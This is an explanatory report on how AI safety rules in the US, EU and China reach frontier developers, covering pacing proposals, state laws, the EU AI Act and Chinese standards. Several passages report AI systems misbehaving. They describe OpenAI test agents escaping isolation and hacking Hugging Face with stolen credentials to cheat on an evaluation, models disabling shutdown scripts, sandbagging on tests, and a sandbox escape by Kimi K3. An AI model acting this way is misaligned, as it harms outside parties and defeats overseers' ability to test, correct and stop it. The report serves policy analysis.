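# When AI safety rules bind developers in one country but not in China

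## What is the problem with binding AI developers in only one country?

AI safety rules are legal requirements that aim to reduce the harm artificial intelligence can cause, from cyberattacks to the loss of human control over AI systems. Recent debate over these rules centres on frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. A government can bind frontier developers inside its borders but has much less power over a laboratory that trains its models abroad. Most frontier developers work in the United States and their closest rivals work in China, so a law passed by Congress may leave a coverage gap, binding American companies but not their main competitors.

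Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the American companies sometimes called "frontier labs". Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train frontier models. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are among the best-known Chinese developers. Epoch AI, a research group that scores models on a single capability index, finds that American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023. The capability lead, meaning how far Chinese models trail American ones, has averaged seven months and stayed between four and 14. The index covers only released models, and companies also hold models back, so the lead in the models they have in-house could be longer or shorter.

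AI rules are national because a regulator can fine a company, inspect its offices or question its staff only where courts and police will back the demand. No international body has the power to license a model or enter a laboratory. Governments cooperate mostly on science. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, but made no policy recommendations. It found that most management of AI risk remains voluntary and that a few jurisdictions are beginning to turn some practices into law. Those laws tend to follow how a country already regulates. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* observes that China and the United States have both extended the way they governed the internet, China with a large body of binding rules and the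 United States with markets, lawsuits and existing agencies.

Chips, models and model outputs do cross borders. Washington can affect a laboratory in China that no American safety rule binds through export controls, which are legal restrictions on selling chips, chipmaking tools or access to them abroad. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's AI institute, estimates that world AI compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, having grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for more than 60% of that compute.

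Models cross borders more easily than chips. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download and run it, and no government can recall the copies. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight. In October 2026, an entry in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* ranked Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, level with closed models from six to seven months earlier. Capabilities also pass from American to Chinese models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A Chinese developer that distils an American model gets part of the benefit of American research without coming under American rules. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, but it denies ever having sought a ban on open-weight models.

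### Four kinds of domestic rule

How much it matters that a rule binds developers in only one country depends on what the rule requires. A disclosure rule requires developers to report how they assess risk, what their tests found, and which incidents occurred. Many companies already publish some of this, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that issued or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Writing these documents takes staff time and may show rivals a little of a company's methods, but it hardly delays a model. The main drawback of a one-country disclosure rule is that officials learn how American laboratories handle a danger but learn nothing comparable about Chinese ones.

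A testing rule requires outsiders to examine a model before its release. Anthropic proposed binding audits of frontier models earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A thirty-day delay is a small part of the seven-month American lead. Ninety days, the period in an early draft of the American executive order on AI, would be most of the four months to which the lead has at times shrunk. But a test before release delays sales, not research, so the developer can keep improving its next model in the meantime. The larger weakness is that these tests give little protection to users who can download an untested Chinese model of similar ability.

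Licensing goes further by requiring developers to get government permission before they train or release a model. If officials refuse to license a dangerous American model and a Chinese developer publishes an equivalent seven months later, the refusal has delayed the danger by seven months. That delay may be valuable if defenders use the time to repair vulnerable software. But it is a much smaller gain than preventing the danger altogether, and the company that lost sales will point this out.

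The coverage gap matters most for limits on the pace of development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities improve, without stopping development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. The AI Futures Project, which publishes AI scenarios and policy proposals, outlines possible legal limits in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). One option would require companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and 25% to safety research that they publish, leaving about 5% for making models more capable. Another would let companies automate AI research only with models that are at least nine months old. The strictest limit would require companies to devote all their compute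 to customers, which amounts to a pause.

Rules that bind only American developers can shrink their lead over Chinese developers. If American models are seven months ahead and a limit halves the speed of American progress while Chinese progress continues at its current speed, the lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after fourteen months. This result depends mostly on the assumption about Chinese speed, which the AI Futures Project disputes because slower American laboratories would leave Chinese ones with weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal.

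### The argument for waiting

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, observes in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that opponents of AI regulation constantly invoke competition with China. Set out in steps, their argument runs:

1. A safety rule slows the developers it binds.
2. It does not slow developers in China.
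3. The ground that the country loses to China as a result is dangerous to lose.
4. Therefore the country should not adopt the rule until China adopts an equivalent one.

Sheehan points to China's record as evidence on whether rules slow developers. China has issued more than half a dozen binding national AI regulations since 2021, with heavier testing before release than anything Washington has considered, and its companies have largely caught up over the same period. The rules did delay some early products by several months. Sheehan does not credit them with the later success, which owed more to capital, talent and engineering. The example is good evidence that a country can test models before release and still compete. It is much weaker evidence about pace limits, which are meant to slow development, because the Chinese rules mostly govern the content that models may produce for the public.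 The remaining question is how many months developers would lose to their competitors under each kind of rule.

The argument assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down, which is hard to show. Whether they would depends on whether American and European rules apply to Chinese companies that sell abroad, what Beijing already requires at home, whether Chinese officials and companies would accept an equivalent limit, and what export controls or a negotiated agreement could add. If any of these could slow Chinese developers, a country would not face the all-or-nothing choice that the argument presents.

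Some powerful people and companies believe that losing ground in AI is dangerous. "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," President Trump said in September 2026, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Super intelligence, or SI, has been the US government's official term for AI since that day; Chinese documents still say AI. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead because the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern the technology. Anthropic would also profit from an American lead, though that does not make the argument wrong. The ChinaFile contributor who traced each country's AI rules back to its internet regulation doubts that there is a single race, because "artificial intelligence" covers many technologies, a small lead on some measure may make no practical difference, and talk of a national lead in some future superhuman AI is speculative.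 The contributor does see real racing in military uses. The danger of losing ground therefore depends on how much is lost, how the other side would use its lead, and why two governments might race even if both would rather slow down.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if the danger of losing ground is also greater than the harm the rule would prevent. That comparison will come out differently for a reporting duty than for a halt to training. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed.

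The case for regulating alone begins with the harm a country's own developers can cause. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as disruption of the labour market, and domestic developers can be the source of any of them. A rule that makes an American model less likely to break out of a test environment and damage other companies' systems reduces the risk whatever China does. In an example from the AI Futures Project, developing AI at full speed might carry a 75% chance that AI systems irreversibly take over, and American rules that kept the country ahead of China might cut that to about 40%. Nobody can measure such probabilities today, but the example shows how a country that is ahead can give up some of its lead to work on safety. Domestic rules do far less against a criminal who downloads a Chinese open-weight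 model, as advocates of acting alone have to concede.

### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Until the spring of 2026 the Trump administration had mostly avoided regulating frontier AI, arguing that rules would help China. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too great a cybersecurity risk to release to the public. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described as a sharp change of approach. Trump was due to sign an AI executive order on May 21, but he cancelled hours before the ceremony after talking with Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Trump told reporters that the United States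 was leading China and that the order might "get in the way of that lead".

Trump signed a slimmer version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, but states that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The argument about China had nearly blocked even this voluntary testing.

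An accident seven weeks later had nothing to do with China. On July 21 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and test data. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could exploit computer systems, with some safeguards reduced, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers with stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, to get information that would let them cheat on the test. An independent review by the evaluation group METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked the company over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and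 files on an unauthorised message board.

The social scientist Hannes Cools, quoted in WVPE's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* (2026), disputed the picture of AI acting on its own, pointing out that people had decided to switch the safeguards off. Whether the models or people were to blame, the failure happened inside an American company, where an American rule could have covered it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused its model training, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the pace of development might have to allow society time to adapt.

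On July 28, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Senior executives were among the signatories (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the government to support an international effort, not a rule binding only American companies.

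Amodei's essay followed in September. Amodei's mind had changed about speed because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and because the Hugging Face agents had shown what a more capable swarm might do. Amodei feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within six to 12 months. The essay called for a slowdown that would start with Anthropic alone, then extend to companies in democratic countries and then to the rest of the world. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the essay's condition was that the slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies. Altman agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing.

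The White House still preferred voluntary commitments to legislation. On September 29, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Amodei, signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits that creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a law combining risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Amodei still rejected a complete halt, partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first.

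## How far do American and European rules reach a Chinese developer?

Congress has not passed the law Amodei wants. The binding rules on frontier models come from California, New York and the European Union, and none of them exempts foreign companies. Whether each law covers a Chinese developer depends on the connection it requires between a company and the jurisdiction.

A legislature can apply an AI law to companies established in its territory, to models trained there, or to models that people buy or use there. Either of the first two would leave out a developer that is established in Hangzhou and trains its models there. The third is a market-access rule, which applies to whoever offers a model in the country, wherever it was trained. Product law works this way. For example, a toy maker in Shenzhen must meet European safety standards for the toys it sells in Europe. AI laws usually add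 thresholds of compute or revenue, so that small developers are exempt from the heavier duties.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The law's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as any person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. The definition does not mention compute that another company used to train a stronger model whose outputs the developer trains on. A developer that relies on this technique, called distillation, might therefore build a capable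 model and stay below the threshold.

Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a model, and must tell the state about any critical safety incident, such as a loss of control that injures someone, within 15 days. Large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. About every three months, they must send the state a summary of any assessment they have made of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Alibaba's AI laboratory would meet the revenue threshold because the whole group's sales count. A Chinese start-up might not, and it would then face no fine for neglecting its duties, because the civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation apply only to large developers.

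SB 53 has no clause about location, so read literally, it covers a laboratory in Hangzhou that has never had a customer in California. Judges would probably read it more narrowly, because American courts usually presume that a state legislature means to govern only conduct connected with the state, and the Constitution limits a state's power over companies with no ties to it.

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the State Senate's records applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, so it can cover a Chinese developer's model that is deployed there. The governor signed the final amendments on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. An earlier version would have covered only models that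 also cost more than $100 million in compute to train, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains. The final version copies California's definition, which has no cost test. A cost test would have favoured Chinese developers that can train strong models cheaply.

Most of New York's duties resemble California's, though developers have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. New York also adds something close to a registration requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement, which for a private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more. The state will publish a list of companies that have filed, so anyone can see which Chinese developers are missing. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. Other violations by large developers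 cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

The United States has no federal equivalent. Congress had enacted no comprehensive AI law by early 2026, according to the University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths*. The FRONTIER Act, which would create a civilian-led federal framework for frontier AI, was still a bill in August. On November 18, California published recommendations for new state legislation to close a federal oversight "gap", Varona reported in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026).

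In its March 2026 policy framework, the White House proposed that Congress bar states from regulating how companies develop models, and SB 53 yields to federal law under its own terms. If Congress overrode the states without writing a comparable federal rule, it would free Chinese developers as well as American ones from state requirements.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is a market-access rule. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. The rule applies whether the provider charges for the model or gives it away, as the French law firm UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* explains, so publishing weights for free does not exempt a Chinese developer.

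The EU AI Act requires all providers to document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, test them with simulated attacks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. A Chinese developer that trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore have the EU's heaviest duties but none under SB 53 or the RAISE Act.

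The Act's open-source exemption matters to the many Chinese developers that publish their weights. Huxiu's Chinese-language legal commentary *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026) warns them not to rely on it. A provider that releases a model under a free licence, with its weights and architecture public, does not have to prepare the technical documentation. It must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the training summary, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Anyone who builds a chatbot on an open model and offers it in the EU must also tell users they are talking to a machine. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

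The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives a later date, 2027, for models already on the market, which would include DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice on general-purpose AI. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the list. A second voluntary code, on labelling AI-generated content, had about 190 signatories by August 2026. Huxiu found no Chinese model developer among them and identified only one Chinese-funded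 company, the computer maker Lenovo.

A provider can lawfully decline to sign the code. It must then show compliance by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, and UGGC Avocats expects non-signatories to face stricter checks. Huxiu suggests that Chinese companies may also have a domestic reason not to sign, since a visible push into Europe could prompt Beijing to restrict exports of frontier model weights. Companies can dislike the code without that motive, as Meta's refusal shows, and a missing signature is weak evidence of whether a developer meets its legal duties.

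### Voluntary American measures

The US federal government's measures are voluntary. An order Trump signed in June set up a classified process for testing what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Developers that join the order's framework can help the government choose the "trusted partners" who get early access after its 30-day review, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. A Chinese company would have no reason to join, since it would be handing an unreleased model to American security officials.

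Officials presented the finished framework to leading American companies on August 4 and do not plan to publish it. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, citing people familiar with the process, that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that raise national security risks and appears to leave out open-weight models. If so, it omits the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most, and it may give any developer trying to catch up a reason to publish its weights. Because the text is secret, nobody outside the briefing can confirm which models it covers.

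The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 calls for each company to have internal controls, outside audits, an internal team that checks the controls, and a board committee that oversees the whole. According to the Hindustan Times, the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it with Trump, and OpenAI sent its president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign. The text allows for later codification. Business Standard points out that it names no common auditor or testing method. The accord does not cover Chinese companies or American companies that did not sign.

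### A developer in Hangzhou

Suppose a private company in Hangzhou earns $800 million a year and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, enough to exceed every threshold above.

The Chinese developer first trains the model at home and uses it for the company's own research. The EU's duties have not started, because the company has offered nothing on the EU market. New York's law does not apply either. California's SB 53 does apply on its literal wording, and would entitle the state to quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but a court would probably ask what connection the company had to California. The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face at this stage, during internal testing.

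The company then sells access to the model in California and the EU, so it must publish its risk framework and test results under SB 53 and meet the EU's full set of systemic-risk duties. The RAISE Act will also apply from January unless the company blocks New Yorkers from buying the service. California can fine the company at most $1 million per violation, less than half a day of its revenue, while the EU can fine it up to 3% of its turnover, $24 million, or about eleven days of revenue.

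Next it publishes the weights, and an American cloud company starts serving the model to its own customers. SB 53 counts publishing the weights as deployment, because its definition includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. The developer must therefore publish a transparency report, which can be part of the model card, the description that developers usually release with a model. The American host has no duties under SB 53 because it did not train the model. Its position in New York is less clear. The RAISE Act covers models "operating" in the state and places most duties on the developer, but one penalty clause refers to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" there without a filed disclosure. The Act doesn't define that term, so a regulator might try to apply the clause to a host. In the EU, the open licence does not exempt the developer from any of its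 systemic-risk duties.

Finally, the company rents advanced chips in a third country to train its next model. The location of the chips doesn't trigger any of the three laws unless they are in New York. Rented chips fall under export controls, including the US chip rule of November 2026.

| What the developer does | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | EU AI Act | Voluntary US measures |
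|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Trains and uses the model in Hangzhou | Applies on its literal wording, doubtful in court | Does not apply | Does not apply | No effect |
| (b) Sells access in California and the EU | Applies in full | Applies if the service is open to New Yorkers | Applies in full | No effect unless the developer volunteers |
| (c) Publishes the weights, which an American host serves | Applies to the developer, not to the host | Applies to the developer if the model runs in New York; unclear for the host | Applies to the developer in full despite the open licence | August framework reportedly omits open-weight models |
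| (d) Rents chips in a third country | Adds nothing to (a) | Applies only if the chips are in New York | Does not apply | No effect |

### What a regulator can do about it

The table describes legal reach, meaning whom a law covers. Whether officials can enforce the law against a company is a separate question, and it depends on what the company has to lose in their territory.

If the Hangzhou company has an office, a bank account or customers who owe it money in California or the EU, a court can order a fine to be paid out of those assets. Otherwise, the regulator would need a Chinese court to collect the money, and courts generally refuse to enforce the penalties of foreign governments. Article 54 of the EU's AI Act tries to solve part of this problem in advance. It requires providers from outside the EU to appoint a representative there before they offer a general-purpose model in the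 EU, with an exception for open-source models that pose no systemic risk. The representative gives the AI Office a contact, but a company that ignores the rest of the Act can ignore this requirement too.

Regulators can also cut a company off from their market. The AI Office can require a provider to withdraw a model, and if the provider refuses, governments can turn to the businesses that distribute it, such as app stores and cloud hosts. Something similar happened to DeepSeek under Italian privacy enforcement. In January 2025 the company told Italy's data-protection authority that it did not operate there and that European law did not apply to it. The authority ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data, and by then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. Denying that European law applied did not protect the company's access to the market, but an order about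 an app could not restrict the model's weights.

Companies that want corporate customers are easier to pressure. According to Huxiu, Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into its product management software. Alibaba therefore has European contracts to protect, and European officials can question Siemens. A start-up that only offers its models for download has no such contracts or customers to lose. The rules are weakest against developers who give their models away, although those models can do as much damage as the models of companies with paying customers.

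Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can take down the files but cannot patch or switch off the copies. By contrast, Anthropic's closed model Fable 5 briefly went offline worldwide in June 2026 after the Trump administration put export controls on the company's frontier models. Huxiu describes this as one reason European companies now prefer Chinese weights that they can run on their own machines, since no foreign supplier can cut them off. For the same reason, no regulator can eliminate a dangerous model by giving its developer orders once its weights have been downloaded.

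Officials can still regulate the people who run copies of a model. They can require a hosting company in their own country to drop it, or forbid banks and hospitals to use it. Such a ban would not stop criminals, and it would cost local firms money. Huxiu reports that the Estonian company Floxy cut its costs by about 92% when it moved to DeepSeek-V3. A government can also test what a published model can do without the developer's consent, because its testers can download the model, but only after its release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, has published an evaluation of DeepSeek, according to Axios.

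Enforcing these rules takes staff and political will. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe that the Commission is enforcing the Act too slowly and with too few resources. If the Commission struggles to supervise companies that respond to it, it will find it harder to pursue a Chinese developer that doesn't.

### Rules on sale and rules on training

A country can reach foreign developers by regulating the sale and use of models within its borders. It can require anyone who offers a model there to publish test results, report incidents, or pass through testing or licensing before release, and it can bar those who do not comply. Such rules work well against companies that want to sell there, but poorly against open weights.

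American and European rules on training and internal use don't reach work done inside China. For example, an executive order that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September contemplates placing independent verifiers inside frontier AI companies, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. These embedded evaluators would be outside assessors with employee-like access. California can send them to an office in San Francisco, but only the Chinese authorities could let them into one in Hangzhou. Likewise, only the Chinese authorities could enforce in China a cap on the compute a company uses to make models more capable, or a rule that it may automate research only with older models.

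A government could ban the sale of any model whose developer broke a limit while training it. The EU already takes a step in this direction by requiring a summary of the training data. But officials would have to rely on the developer's own account of what happened in its data centres. California's legislature recognised a similar problem at home, and told the state's technology department to consider whether outsiders can verify which developers SB 53 covers. A Chinese developer that preferred speed to foreign sales could also give up the American and European markets and carry on training.

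## What rules already bind developers in China?

The Chinese authorities already enforce many rules on AI developers. China issues narrow regulations, each aimed at one problem and reusing tools from earlier ones, rather than a single AI law like the EU's. Sheehan reports that officials call this approach "small, fast, flexible". The lead regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also polices online content.

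### The binding rules in order

Rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in 2022, according to Mint's *China is moving fast on AI. It’s also keeping it in line*. They govern the software that picks the next video or news story a user sees. A company whose algorithm can sway public opinion must register it with the government and let users turn off personalised recommendations.

Regulations on "deep synthesis" (synthetic voices, faces and similar media) followed in early 2023. Providers must verify their users' identities, label realistic fakes, and remind users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit.

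The rules that matter most to frontier developers are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They require providers to train on lawfully obtained data and keep output in line with "core socialist values". A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output, retrain the model and report the content to the authorities. Services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include most public chatbots, must also pass a security assessment and register before they launch.

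Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video with a visible mark and another in the file's metadata.

Regulators added two more sets of rules in April 2026. Concordia AI, an AI safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, describes both in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026). The rules on AI companions, which took effect on July 15, ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. Regulators dropped a proposed requirement that a human take over the conversation when a user seems suicidal, and replaced it with a looser requirement to intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

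The other April measure requires companies, universities and research institutes to set up AI ethics committees, which review projects before they go ahead. Some high-risk projects need a further review by outside experts. This is the clearest case of a Chinese rule that applies to work inside the laboratory, but its force is hard to judge because two state institutes have only announced plans for the standards that committees will use to assess risk.

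The 2023 measures apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including foreign companies. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public, so they are a market-access rule, like the EU's AI Act. A Hangzhou company has no duties under them if it trains a model and uses it only for its own research, or if it sells access only in California and the EU.

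### What a company must do before release

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the Chinese public must first screen the training data, test the model's answers and submit the results of this self-assessment to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public registry. Officials call this process filing, but it works much like a licence because a company cannot lawfully launch without it.

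TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the instructions for the assessment in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says the document sets a clear standard for the assessment that Article 17 of the 2023 measures requires.

Screening starts with the training data. According to *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026), the company samples 4,000 items from a body of data and must blacklist the source if more than 5% (200 items) contain "illegal and negative" information.

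TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) defines what counts as bad with a list of 31 safety risks. They include subversion, separatism, terrorism, discrimination, breaches of business ethics, and violations of privacy and reputation. The company then writes a bank of test questions that covers these risks. Sheehan's examples of topics are incitement to subvert state power and age discrimination. The model must answer at least 90% of the questions acceptably.

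TC260 uses two further lists of questions to keep developers from passing by training the model to refuse anything political. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of the ordinary questions it ought to answer. After launch, the company must also suspend users who repeatedly try to provoke forbidden output.

These tests do not measure whether a model could help a trained biologist make a pathogen, or whether it would resist being switched off. The question bank covers terrorism and violence, so it probably includes crude requests for a bomb recipe. TC260 also tells providers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy themselves, and for the use of AI to make malware or biological and chemical weapons. It sets no test or pass mark for either instruction.

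Some companies gave up on generative AI because of these requirements and moved to industrial applications. Sheehan finds that enforcement has since become far more streamlined, because regulators learned how the technology works through years of meetings with companies.

### Where binding rules end and guidance begins

Chinese AI policy has several layers, from binding regulations to voluntary standards, according to *AI Policy in China*, a published Concordia AI talk. Laws passed by the national legislature rank highest, followed by regulations that the CAC issues with other ministries, including all the regulations described above. National standards labeled GB are mandatory, while those labeled GB/T are recommended. Technical documents and governance frameworks have no legal force of their own.

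TC260-003 began on the bottom layer and has since moved up one. The government reissued its contents as a national standard, GB/T 45654, which has been in force since November 1, 2025, according to the translated text of Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). The standard is still only recommended. But the original document also serves as a reference for regulators judging a service's safety, and a company that fails its tests is unlikely to get onto the registry. The 90% pass mark is therefore close to an obligation for a company waiting for approval.

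Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translates these documents, considers it unclear how far companies will heed the standards amid the rush to develop new models (CSET, 2025). This doubt is most reasonable for the months after registration, when a company updates its model and no launch is waiting on approval.

Most of what China has written about severe AI risks is guidance that developers don't have to follow to get any approval. The revised Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, has a new clause on AI, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found that the clause adds no legal requirements. The same briefing covers TC260's guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, which are voluntary and mention frontier risks only briefly.

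In May 2026 the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy on AI agents. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the policy names "operational loss of control" as a risk and calls on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Such policies set direction and usually carry no penalties. The article also reports that China has begun to draft a mandatory national standard on agent safety. Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, expects it to be the first of its kind in the world.

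### What Framework 3.0 adds on loss of control

The fullest official account of severe AI risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a state committee, wrote version 3.0 with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance and released it on September 14, 2026, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260 also produced version 2.0, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as "not a binding regulatory document", though one that might preview later standards and regulations.

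Each version of TC260's framework has treated loss of control as less remote. In 2024 TC260 wrote that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. In 2025 it added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, and a principle of preventing loss of control. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats some of this behaviour as having already happened. It describes models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, models that deliberately lowered their performance once they detected a test, and models that broke out of isolation into real outside systems to raise their test scores. That last behaviour matches OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July, although TC260 names no company.

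Chinese models have similar failings. The Standard reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past a sandbox, an isolated test environment, at the UK's AI Security Institute in August.

TC260 also writes in the preface that AI has begun to show self-accelerating improvement, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction escape their control. Amodei gave much the same reason for wanting a slowdown, but TC260 makes innovation the first priority. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control, and for work towards shared international criteria for catastrophic risks.

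The advice on agents is more practical. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, an opinion piece on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, an appendix recommends giving each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. It also recommends that a human approve high-risk operations and that operators withdraw an agent's credentials when retiring it. The framework also sorts risks into five grades and proposes regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision with some protection from liability.

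TC260's list of safety risks is wider than an American reader might expect. Alongside deceptive models, it includes ideological threats and other countries' export controls, because these controls could cut off chips and software. TC260 acknowledges that users can strip the safeguards from open-weight models and that the developer cannot repair every copy. It also notes that outsiders find the safeguards of closed models hard to audit.

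### The planned AI law

A comprehensive AI law could turn some of this guidance into obligations, but China did not have one as of November 3, 2026. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, promised that day to speed up "foundational, comprehensive" legislation, together with rules on data, compute, algorithms and important uses of AI. Safety standards and ethical guidelines would cover the whole life cycle of AI systems, which could include training and internal testing, two stages the 2023 measures do not cover.

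Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý*, a Vietnamese report on the same announcement, adds that developers and operators would have to strengthen risk management and disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities. Companies would get transition periods, and the government would keep encouraging open development of AI until 2030.

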